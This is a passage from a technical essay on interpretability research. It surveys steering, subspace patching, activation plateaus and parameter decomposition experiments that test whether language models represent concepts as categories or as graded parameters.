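A large model has to name things and estimate how big, warm or likely they are, often from the same activation. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes how different arrangements of activity suit different tasks. Suppose that animals are either small or large and either furry or smooth. If a layer keeps only size, later layers can work out any animal's size but not whether it is furry. If the layer stores size and fur along perpendicular directions, the four kinds form a square, and a readout for size that works on furry animals also works on smooth ones. There are 16 ways to sort four kinds into two groups, and a linear readout of the square can produce 14 of them. The other two separate small furry and large smooth animals from the rest, as in Olah's example of black circles and white triangles.

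If the four kinds instead have unrelated activations in three or more dimensions, a linear readout can produce all 16 groupings. But a size readout learned from furry animals may fail on smooth ones. A model that has to judge sizes and also recall arbitrary facts, such as party emblems, could therefore benefit from both arrangements.

The form of a model's output is a poor guide to whether it computes with concepts or graded parameters. A language model produces words, but its immediate output is a graded probability for every possible token. Even in the face-naming network, which outputs names, units followed continuous axes right up to the final comparison. Generators of church scenes output continuous pixel values, yet they had units for doors and trees. Which kind of variable a model uses probably varies by property and by layer, with gradations surviving where a later step uses them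 and thresholds appearing where a later step requires a decision.

That expectation is still mostly extrapolated from small networks and from vision. None of these studies trained the same architecture on the same images twice, once to name the objects and once to report their size and rotation. Kuoch and colleagues' rendered objects have both kinds of label, so they would suit that experiment.

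## What happens when internal variables are moved

Researchers can change a unit's activation during a run to see how this affects what the network does, which measurements of the unit's responses to faces or animals don't show. The most common version of this experiment swaps one familiar concept for another, and its result doesn't distinguish concept-level variables from generative parameters.

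### Why swaps don't decide the question

Suppose a researcher records the activation for "elephant" at the point where the drawing half of Bushnaq's network begins, and pastes it into a run that started with "giraffe". The network will draw an elephant, because its later layers now receive exactly the same input as in a run that started with "elephant". The result is the same whether those layers read fifty scalars or one variable per animal.

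Swapping only part of the activation, as in the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento", shows which part carries the concept, but that part may still be a combination of values for several parameters. If a giraffe has size 8 and neck length 9, and an elephant has size 10 and neck length 2, then adding 2 to the size and subtracting 7 from the neck length turns the giraffe into the elephant. Switching off a giraffe label and switching on an elephant label could change the activation in the same way.

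A test can distinguish the two accounts only if it moves the activation to a value that familiar animals don't produce, where the accounts predict different pictures.

| Change to the activation | Later layers read parameters | Later layers read one variable per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway from horse to giraffe | An animal with a medium-length neck | A horse, a giraffe, or a faint mixture of both |
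| Neck length beyond any in the training data | An even longer neck, at least up to a point | No further change, or a broken picture |
| Neck length alone, starting from a horse | A long-necked horse | Little change, or a sudden switch to a giraffe |

Failures are hard to interpret, as with the large circles in Sethi and colleagues' experiments. The result of the halfway test also depends on the path. If a layer stores a quantity as an angle on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two points 120 degrees apart is only 0.5 from the centre. The midpoint has the correct angle but half the usual strength, so a later neuron with a threshold of 0.6 would not respond to it. A researcher who moves the activation in a straight line may therefore get a bad result even though the network uses a continuous variable.

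### A known mean and a known spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the generative parameters of the data are known. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999 drawn from a normal distribution, which has two parameters, its mean and its standard deviation, or spread. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities the model assigned to the next number closely matched the true distribution.

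When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations in layer 14 traced a smooth curve. Varying the spread from 20 to 200 around a mean of 500 produced another curve, perpendicular to the first. Linear probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for means close to those two, so no single direction measured the mean over the whole range.

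They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by editing the last layer's activations. The usual method, *linear steering*, adds a multiple of the difference between two average activations. With the average activations for 300 and 700, adding half the difference should give 500. The output reached a mean of 500, but its spread was far above 100. When the researchers instead followed a curve fitted through the average activations for the means in between, the spread stayed close to 100.

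Normal distributions don't by themselves require a curve. The logarithm of the probability of a number $n$ is

$$\log p(n) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n - \frac{n^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{terms that don't depend on } n,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the spread. With a fixed spread, changing the mean changes only the first term, and in direct proportion. A network could therefore give the mean one direction in its final activations, and linear steering would then work. The failure of linear steering shows that this model did something more complicated.

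The mean and the spread also didn't combine by simple addition. Sarfati and colleagues added the separate movements along the two curves to predict the activation for a new mean and a new spread, but the result didn't match the model's real activations. This differs from Bushnaq's proposal that a model can represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant". The activations may still contain both parameters in a less convenient form.

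An independent reproduction found the same curves and steering results. Addition also failed in the reproduction, with the largest errors where both parameters were far from their central values. The reproduction didn't match the reported accuracy of predicting a probe for one mean from the probes for other means, even with the original code.

The steering experiment tests the later computation only weakly. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and applies its output weights. The fitted curve also passes through the average activations for means such as 400 and 500, so following it mostly reproduces activations the model produces anyway. When the researchers planned a path with the probes instead of the averages, the spread stayed steady only between means of about 300 and 500.

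The model doesn't always follow the constant-spread curve on its own, either. In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers came from a distribution with mean 300 and the rest from one with mean 700. The model's predicted mean soon moved to 700, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. A wide distribution is a reasonable response to a sudden change, so an activation that leaves the curve isn't always unnatural.

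### Steering along curves

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared curved and straight paths on more tasks. Most of their experiments used layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer. They then reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve, called the *activation manifold*, through them in calendar order.

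They built a *behaviour manifold* from the model's outputs in a similar way. For each answer, they averaged the probability of each of the seven days and of everything else combined. They then fitted another curve to the square roots of these averages. Taking square roots makes ordinary distance a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The researchers then replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path between two answers. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the curved path made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. The straight path made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". They also added up how far the outputs were from the behaviour manifold along each path.

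| Task | Departure from ordinary outputs, curved path | Departure from ordinary outputs, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also did the reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting activation paths matched the activation manifold better than straight lines did, with $R^2$ values (1 is a perfect match) of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42.

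Much of this could happen even if the model represented the days as seven unrelated categories. Suppose each day has its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and the model applies a softmax to ten times the seven readouts. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, Monday and Thursday each get a probability of 49%, and Tuesday gets 0.3%. A curved path makes Tuesday and Wednesday likely in turn simply because the researcher drew it through their points. Distances along the two manifolds would also agree, since both would depend mainly on the number of steps between days. The steering results show that familiar activations produce familiar outputs, which would be true under either account.

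Other measurements are better evidence that the days are ordered inside the model. Straight-line distances between the weekday activations correlated at 0.89 with distances along the behaviour manifold. If the days were represented as seven perpendicular directions, they would all be equally far apart. The model also assigned most of the probability left over from the right answer to the days next to it. A harder steering test would fit the curve without some of the days, then check whether it still passes through them.

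In another task, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5-by-5 grid and gave a language model the sequence of words from a random walk across it. The model learned which words were neighbours from the prompt alone. The researchers then fitted a surface through the activations for the 25 positions. Moving along one coordinate of this surface changed only the predicted horizontal position, and moving along the other changed only the vertical position. This is close to changing one parameter while keeping the rest fixed. The caveat about fitting a curve through known answers applies here too, but the model can't have learned this particular grid in training.

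The case most like Bushnaq's network is a small model trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues moved its activation between two car positions in 20 steps, along both a curved path and a straight one. On the curved path, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, the car was blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to its destination. So the decoder produced intermediate car positions from intermediate activations, provided they stayed on the curve. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and behaviour manifolds in this task, but this is less convincing than the predicted frames because they calculated the "behaviour" from distances between activations.

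All of these experiments changed a variable that directly determined the output. Wurgaft and colleagues say the more interesting case is an intermediate variable, such as an object's shape in a model that predicts its weight.

### A circle the calculation doesn't use

Month arithmetic illustrates why intermediate variables matter. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then turning 14 into February. The model represents the months on a circle, so it could have rotated half a turn instead.

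They looked for the layer where the model combines its two inputs. For each variable, such as the starting month, they trained a subspace of the activation so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the answer correctly. If $h_o$ is the activation for the original prompt, $h_c$ the one for the other prompt, and $R$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the edited activation is

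$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o).$$

The researchers used at most 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after the block, accuracy for swapping the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer began to work. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition followed the same pattern.

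The researchers then moved the contents of these subspaces from one task to another. Moving the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model say "February". On month questions, such transfers worked about as often as the model answered correctly by itself. In the opposite direction, moving the contents from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. These edits gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and never made the model name a month.

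The addition prompts also produced different numbers for questions whose sums lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both give March. A variable that stood only for "March" could not have produced that difference. Even when the model got a question wrong, it had often computed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, and made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

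The later step therefore reads a sum rather than an angle on the circle of months. The circle was present throughout the network at the position of the word "August", but at the final position, where the model works out the answer, the researchers couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the same model at layer 28, after this conversion, so their results for months are compatible with a circle that organises the answers but plays no part in calculating them.

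The model's representation of the sum looks more like a set of parameters than a list of categories. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found that the model represents a sum $n$ with $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ and $\cos(2\pi n/T)$, for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each period gives an angle, and the angles together identify the number. Adding 100 leaves all six angles unchanged, which may explain why 14 sometimes became 114. The model uses the same numerical variables for months, weekdays and hours, much as Bushnaq expected a model to use the same size direction for elephants, houses and economies.

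The researchers used these probes to set new angles in questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers changed as predicted. However, they had to make the signals ten times as strong as usual, which suggests that the angles they edited don't fully control the later steps. They also didn't study how the model converts a sum to a month, which could involve a separate detector for each month.

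### When a successful edit finds the wrong variable

Feucht and colleagues chose their subspaces by training them to make edits succeed, and such subspaces can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a subspace can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, even though the model doesn't normally use that subspace for the feature.

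Suppose a layer in a drawing network has three neurons. Neurons A and C both hold the animal's size, while B is 0 on every input. No later weight reads A, and the drawing layers compute

$$\text{drawn size} = 2B + C.$$

A researcher wants to paste the size from a picture of an animal of size 10 into a run with an animal of size 4. The activations $(A, B, C)$ are $(10, 0, 10)$ and $(4, 0, 4)$. The researcher swaps only the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which involves A and B but not C. This adds $(3, 3, 0)$ to the second activation and gives $(7, 3, 4)$. The drawn size is now $2 \times 3 + 4 = 10$, as intended.

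This direction does not hold the variable for size, though the researcher might conclude that it does. The network normally gets the size from C, which is still 4. The edit worked because A supplied the information and B supplied an unused route to the output, which Makelov and colleagues call a "dormant parallel pathway". In this example, patching the neurons one at a time reveals the problem, because swapping A or B alone does nothing, while swapping C alone changes the size from 4 to 10.

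Defenders of subspace methods have replied that tests for this illusion can also reject good explanations. A direction may include neurons that later layers don't use and still identify the right variable. In the same network, swapping the component along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes both A and C from 4 to 10. The A half of this direction is irrelevant, but the edit works through C, the normal route. Whether a pathway counts as dormant also depends on the inputs. If B were 0 for ordinary requests but held the size whenever someone asked for a close-up, it would be a real size variable that seemed dormant only because the researcher had tested too few kinds of requests.

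Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence that the model really uses the subspace, but they don't reject the method. Feucht and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that write strongly to the subspace for the sum. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. This test doesn't bring in values from another prompt, so a dormant pathway can't explain the result in the same way.

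The neurons also fall into groups by period. Two of them represent only whether the sum is odd or even. Removing just these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The network lost the sum's parity but kept most of the information about the sum. One would expect parameters to have separate effects like this, though parity is itself a category with two values.

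### Plateaus between activations

A researcher can also change an activation without first deciding which variable to edit. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tested a prediction about superposition this way. If a network computes with more features than it has dimensions, it has to remove the interference between them. Its output should therefore stay almost the same after a small random change to an activation, and change more when the activation moves along the direction of a real feature.

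Experiments support the first part of the prediction. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between activations after a model's first layer and found regions where the output barely changed. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. The regions seemed to reflect differences in meaning, since dissimilar prompts fell into different regions.

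*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) studied where these regions come from in GPT-2 Large. The researchers took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and moved the activation gradually from one text's value to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, then changed abruptly and stayed close to the second's. For other pairs, it changed at a fairly constant rate. The flat parts, or *plateaus*, became flatter with each layer the signal passed through. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

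According to the table of tests, a network with a separate variable for each animal should show an abrupt change. The change also resembles the switch between countries in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments with blended names. But these researchers moved along paths between words that never blend in ordinary text, and a network with continuous variables could produce plateaus too. If its later layers correct small errors by returning an activation to the nearest point on a manifold, moving off the manifold will have little effect, while moving along it will still change the output. So a plateau is evidence for categories only if the path follows a direction in which the suspected parameter should vary. Plateaus also aren't universal, even within one model, since some pairs produced steady changes.

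Researchers can also use plateaus to check whether an artificial activation resembles a real one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE entries don't have the plateaus found around real activations. The entries may therefore leave out something about how real activations fit together. If so, a sum of entries is not a complete description of an activation.

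### Whether some directions matter more than others

Evidence for the second part of the prediction was initially mixed. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compared SAE directions with random directions that were statistically similar to real activations. The SAE directions affected the output more than the random ones in some cases and less in others, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects.

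*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a stricter comparison. It tests whether the model responds more to two candidate features separately than to mixtures of them. If a direction had a large effect only because it lay in a generally sensitive part of the activation space, its mixtures with other sensitive directions should have large effects too.

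They constructed candidates by subtracting the average activations of paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated real activations towards each candidate, and towards mixtures of two, until the effect near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts of change along the two directions, each measured relative to the amount that crosses the threshold alone. The researchers found the exponent $p$ for which mixtures cross it when

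$$|x|^p + |y|^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, these points form a circle, and an even mixture crosses the threshold at the same total size as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ to cross it. When $p = 2$, the response also can't single out more directions than the layer has dimensions, so a network that favours every feature in superposition needs a larger $p$.

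For Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for directions from paired prompts and 2.19 for SAE directions. It was 2.02 for both random directions and averaged differences between unrelated prompts, and 1.97 for directions of greatest variation. The paired-prompt result held in five other language models, and the exponent fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the paired-prompt directions away from their original orientation.

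The difference is consistent but small. An exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a change along one direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true value is higher because their candidates only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They also consider other explanations, including that the model returns activations to a manifold without favouring any fixed set of directions.

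A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

Even a reliable version of this test would not settle the main question, because networks could favour directions of both kinds. The candidates included languages, which are categories, as well as wealth and sentiment, which come in degrees. A model like the one in Bushnaq's 2025 example might favour all 1,050 of its animal and attribute directions over their mixtures. A researcher would have to look at the circuits that read these directions to learn which represent animals and which represent attributes.

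## Which variables the weights read

A circuit's weights determine whether it reads animals or attributes, so a researcher could try to get the answer directly from them. In Apollo Research's example of a layer that computes $x^2$, the weights resolve a question that the activations do not. Suppose the layer's ten hidden neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x - i)$ for $i = 0, 1, \dots, 9$, and the output weights are $(1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2)$. For $x = 3$, the first three neurons hold 3, 2 and 1 and the others hold 0, so the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. For $x = 3.5$, the output is 12.5, close to the true value of 12.25.

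The same hidden layer would return $x$ if the output weights were $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. It would return the amount by which $x$ exceeds 5 if the sixth neuron had a weight of 1 and the rest had 0. These three networks have identical hidden activations for every input and differ only in their output weights.

Getting the answer from the weights is easy here only because the layer has a single output. In Apollo Research's larger case, one matrix contains the readouts of 80,000 functions added together, and a matrix doesn't show which pieces went into the sum. For example,

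$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pieces in the middle expression read the two entries of the activation separately, while those on the right read their sum and difference. Both sets of pieces add up to the same total, so the weights alone can't show which pair of variables the network uses. *Parameter decomposition* methods choose between such splits by testing which pieces the output depends on for each input.

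### Taking the weights apart

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then trains the components so that the few with the highest estimates reproduce the output by themselves. A penalty on the rank of the components' matrices, the number of independent directions they read, keeps the components simple.

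Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list its drawbacks. Each component needs as much memory as the network, the researcher has to choose in advance how many should be active, and gradients are often a poor guide to what the output depends on. Their own method splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}.$$

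Each subcomponent computes the projection $v_c \cdot a$ and adds $u_c$, scaled by that projection, to the result, so $v_c$ is a readout direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A small additional network estimates the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each subcomponent for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 0, it should be possible to *ablate* the subcomponent, which means removing it or scaling it down by any amount, without changing the output. Training tests this by multiplying each subcomponent by

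$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. The training loss penalises differences between the altered network's output and the original's. It also penalises high importance values, so a subcomponent should count as important only if ablating it does damage. The method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network they tried, including some that the attribution-based method struggled with.

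Random ablations seldom include the combinations that do the most damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for whichever ablations of unimportant subcomponents change the output most. They call the result *adversarial parameter decomposition*. They also added a penalty that favours subcomponents used on fewer inputs. A correction term covers any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original matrix, and it must also be removable.

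### Why one mechanism should stay whole

Suppose a weight matrix copies two-dimensional activations unchanged, and every activation in the data has length 1 and points in one of eight evenly spaced directions. Two subcomponents, one for each axis, reproduce the matrix, and both matter for any activation that doesn't lie on an axis. A decomposition could seem sparser if it had eight subcomponents, each reading and writing one of the eight directions, much as SAEs tile a circle. It could then mark only the matching subcomponent as important for each activation, since that subcomponent alone would produce the right output.

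Free ablation rules this out. For the activation $(1, 0)$, the matching subcomponent returns $(1, 0)$, the correct output. The neighbouring subcomponent, 45 degrees away, reads 0.71 from the same activation and adds $(0.5, 0.5)$. If it were unimportant, the output would be the same with it on or off. With it on, the output is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is 58% too long and 18 degrees off. With all eight on, the output is four times as long as it should be. The two axis subcomponents pass the test because each is either marked as important, and so never ablated, or reads zero.

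Bushnaq and colleagues also describe an extreme version of the problem, in which the decomposition has a separate component for every training input. It would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about how the network works. Researchers would not detect the problem by ablating all the unimportant components together, but ablating them in arbitrary combinations would expose the interference between them.

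Splitting a subcomponent in half doesn't help either. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out, the output would still depend on both halves, so both would have an importance close to 1 and the penalty would rise.

### Attributes, animals or both

A natural test for the method is Bushnaq's 2025 example, in which fifty attribute directions and a thousand animal directions lie in one fifty-dimensional subspace. The method's training objective should favour different decompositions depending on how the weight matrix acts on that subspace.

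| What the matrix reads | Subcomponents in total | Important for an elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes only, all in use every time | 50 | 50 |
| Animals only, to look up facts | 1,000 | 1 |
| Both, with five attributes in use at a time | 1,050 | 6 |
| Both, with all fifty attributes in use every time | 50 | 50 |

When the matrix reads only attributes, training should not produce one subcomponent per animal, just as it doesn't produce the eight directions in the plane. That split would look sparser, with a single important subcomponent for each input, but the animal directions overlap, so the output for an elephant would be about twenty times too large if all the other animals' subcomponents were on.

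A matrix that looks up animals is different because each animal's neuron has a threshold, which removes the effect of the overlaps. When the input is an elephant, the neurons for other animals are off, and ablating their subcomponents leaves them off. Fifty attribute subcomponents could add up to the same matrix, but recognising the elephant would then require all fifty. The method should therefore return a thousand subcomponents, although the subspace has only fifty dimensions.

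If one matrix does both jobs and only a few attributes matter at a time, the method should find both sets. Its subcomponents have to add up to the weights instead of the activation, so it avoids the double counting of an activation dictionary.

The method fails in the last row of the table. If all fifty attributes matter every time, a single subcomponent can read one attribute and write to both the drawing neurons and the animal neurons. Fifty such subcomponents make up the whole matrix. The correct answer has 51 important subcomponents for each input, so the method would return these fifty instead and miss the lookups. Bushnaq and colleagues advise checking that the number of important subcomponents is well below the rank of the matrix. This matrix has a rank of 50, so it would fail that check.

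### A small language model taken apart

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were still "alive", meaning their average importance exceeded a tiny threshold. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text, or about nine per matrix. The matrices have ranks of up to 768, so the model as a whole is far from the failure in the table.

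The average matrix had about 415 live subcomponents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. That average doesn't suggest that the weights read far more directions than there are dimensions, as they would if they looked up a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space. But some matrices had many more subcomponents than others, and a model this small can store only a limited number of facts about individual things.

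To test for splitting, they ran the method with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number alive, the sparsity and the accuracy hardly changed. Even the smallest run had about 19,000 available, roughly twice as many as the main run used. They compared the method with *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoders used more entries when given larger dictionaries, and a geometric check indicated that the extra entries were split versions of existing ones. A stable count is good evidence that the number of subcomponents doesn't simply reflect the chosen dictionary size, though it doesn't show that each subcomponent is correct.

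The researchers also replaced all four MLP blocks with each method's reconstruction. For a given number of active parts, parameter decomposition damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting the parts. However, they had trained the decomposition to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained both on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead. It still held up better than the transcoders when tested on a different objective from the one used in training.

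After "The princess lost", the model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They traced part of this prediction to a chain of four subcomponents that carries the information "female" from "princess" to the next position. One of them is active on various female names and other words about women, but also in some unrelated contexts. Ablating the last one in the chain made "his" the most likely word. The model therefore seems to use an attribute that "princess" shares with other words. The four subcomponents in the chain and two that respond to the verb were enough to predict "her", and they also worked for "The lady lost". But "female" works here as a category, so this example doesn't show that the model computes with a continuous parameter.

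The same example shows that a small set of sufficient parts can mislead. Keeping only those six subcomponents raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, but when an adversary chose which of the others to restore, and by how much, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand an adversary contained 150 subcomponents. Even with all of them kept, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443, so the set still lacked some of the relevant computation.

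The researchers also edited by hand a subcomponent that was active on the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its readout direction and changed what it wrote, so that it promoted the letter "o", which completes a surprised face. The edit worked, which supports their account of what the subcomponent reads. But a conventional edit trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case.

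### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues measure accuracy by *pretraining compute recovered*. A score of 10% means that the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did after 10% of its training. The score was 82% with all subcomponents present and ranged from 8% to 27% under various kinds of ablation. The only published comparison they knew of was an SAE with 16 million entries that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%.

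Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above zero and removing the rest recovered about 12%. Ablating by random amounts also left every important subcomponent in place, but recovered 27%. So the subcomponents marked as unimportant probably still contribute together, and 205 per position is likely an underestimate.

The gap is larger when an adversary searches for harmful ablations. The KL divergence between the original output distribution and the ablated one, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output drastically. This weakens the argument against splitting, which relies on every such combination being harmless to remove.

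Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, though, because a strong enough adversary would break even a correct decomposition. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add noise of 0.001 with a random sign. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary that removes the negative contributions and keeps the 5,000 or so positive ones raises the total to about 5. When they evaluate the decomposition, they make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it is harder to exploit the noise in any one text. They have no satisfactory rule for how much robustness is enough, but they think their decomposition should withstand considerably more than it does.

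### Parameters that are always in use

An objection to the method is that it looks for parts that matter on only a few inputs. Bushnaq's drawing parameters, such as size and tail length, matter for every animal. The penalty on frequent use seems to make this worse. For a subcomponent that is important at $n$ positions in a batch, it is roughly

$$n \log_2(1 + n).$$

One subcomponent that is important at 512 positions has a penalty of about 4,609. Two that are each important at 256 different positions have a combined penalty of about 4,099, so splitting the one into two lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into a single rank-one subcomponent, and splitting it would otherwise bring no benefit.

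The method's developers reply that it can find parts that are constantly in use. In the language model, a general mechanism for attending to the previous token needed only two subcomponents in one attention layer, and both are important on nearly every token. Such parts incur a larger penalty, but removing them would do much more damage to the output. But the developers accept that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all were in use at every position.

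For example, the matrix that copies two numbers can be split into pieces that read the two entries separately or pieces that read their sum and difference. If both pieces matter for every input, the two splits have the same penalty and neither piece is ever ablated. Similarly, with fifty drawing parameters, the method could establish that a layer reads fifty directions and not a thousand, but those directions might be mixtures of size, furriness and the other parameters.

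The method should be better at identifying variables that matter for only some animals, such as antler length, than variables that matter for all of them, such as size. If a neuron that draws antlers is off for most animals, a subcomponent that feeds only this neuron is unimportant for them. If two subcomponents each read a mixture of antler length and size, both would be important for every animal, which would raise the penalty.

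### Weights without a function

A weight can also connect two things without serving any purpose, because their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic studied such accidental connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP block with a transcoder. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get about 331 million *virtual weights*, which are the direct effects of tokens, positions and transcoder features on later features and on the next-token predictions.

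The size of a weight or input was a poor guide to its function. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. One feature was active on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. These inputs nearly cancelled with position inputs that arrived through attention, so their sum was roughly constant.

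Turner and colleagues therefore measured what each weight does. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output distribution. Its *helpfulness* is how much removing it would raise the loss on average. They call a weight *interference* if it is irrelevant or harmful. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

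Even after this filtering, the model was still complicated. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average. About 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still more weights than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of variables is the cause. For example, the model may group tokens by language or part of speech, so that simple rules about groups look like many connections between individual tokens. They also expect similar interference between the pieces that parameter decomposition finds, so identifying a readout direction doesn't show that everything it picks up matters.

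Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, offer a cheaper way to split a matrix. They approximate it as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads a few entries of the activation and writes to a few entries of the output. $A$ and $B$ are fitted to reproduce the original matrix's outputs, using less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed for the same accuracy. One version uses no data.

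They tested the method on GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, using tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. The method needed fewer active connections to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task than transcoders or a modified version of adversarial parameter decomposition did. The original version of that decomposition was not accurate enough for a fair comparison when they replaced a single matrix.

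But fewer connections doesn't mean fewer variables. A variable such as size may lie along a direction that involves hundreds of entries of the residual stream, and a unit that reads only a few of them would capture only part of it. Yan and colleagues also fit the units before testing which of them matter for a task. Free ablation is meant to make units match variables that the network uses, but nothing in this fitting does so. The method is useful for finding small circuits, but it provides little evidence about whether those circuits read concepts or parameters.

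### The closest existing tests

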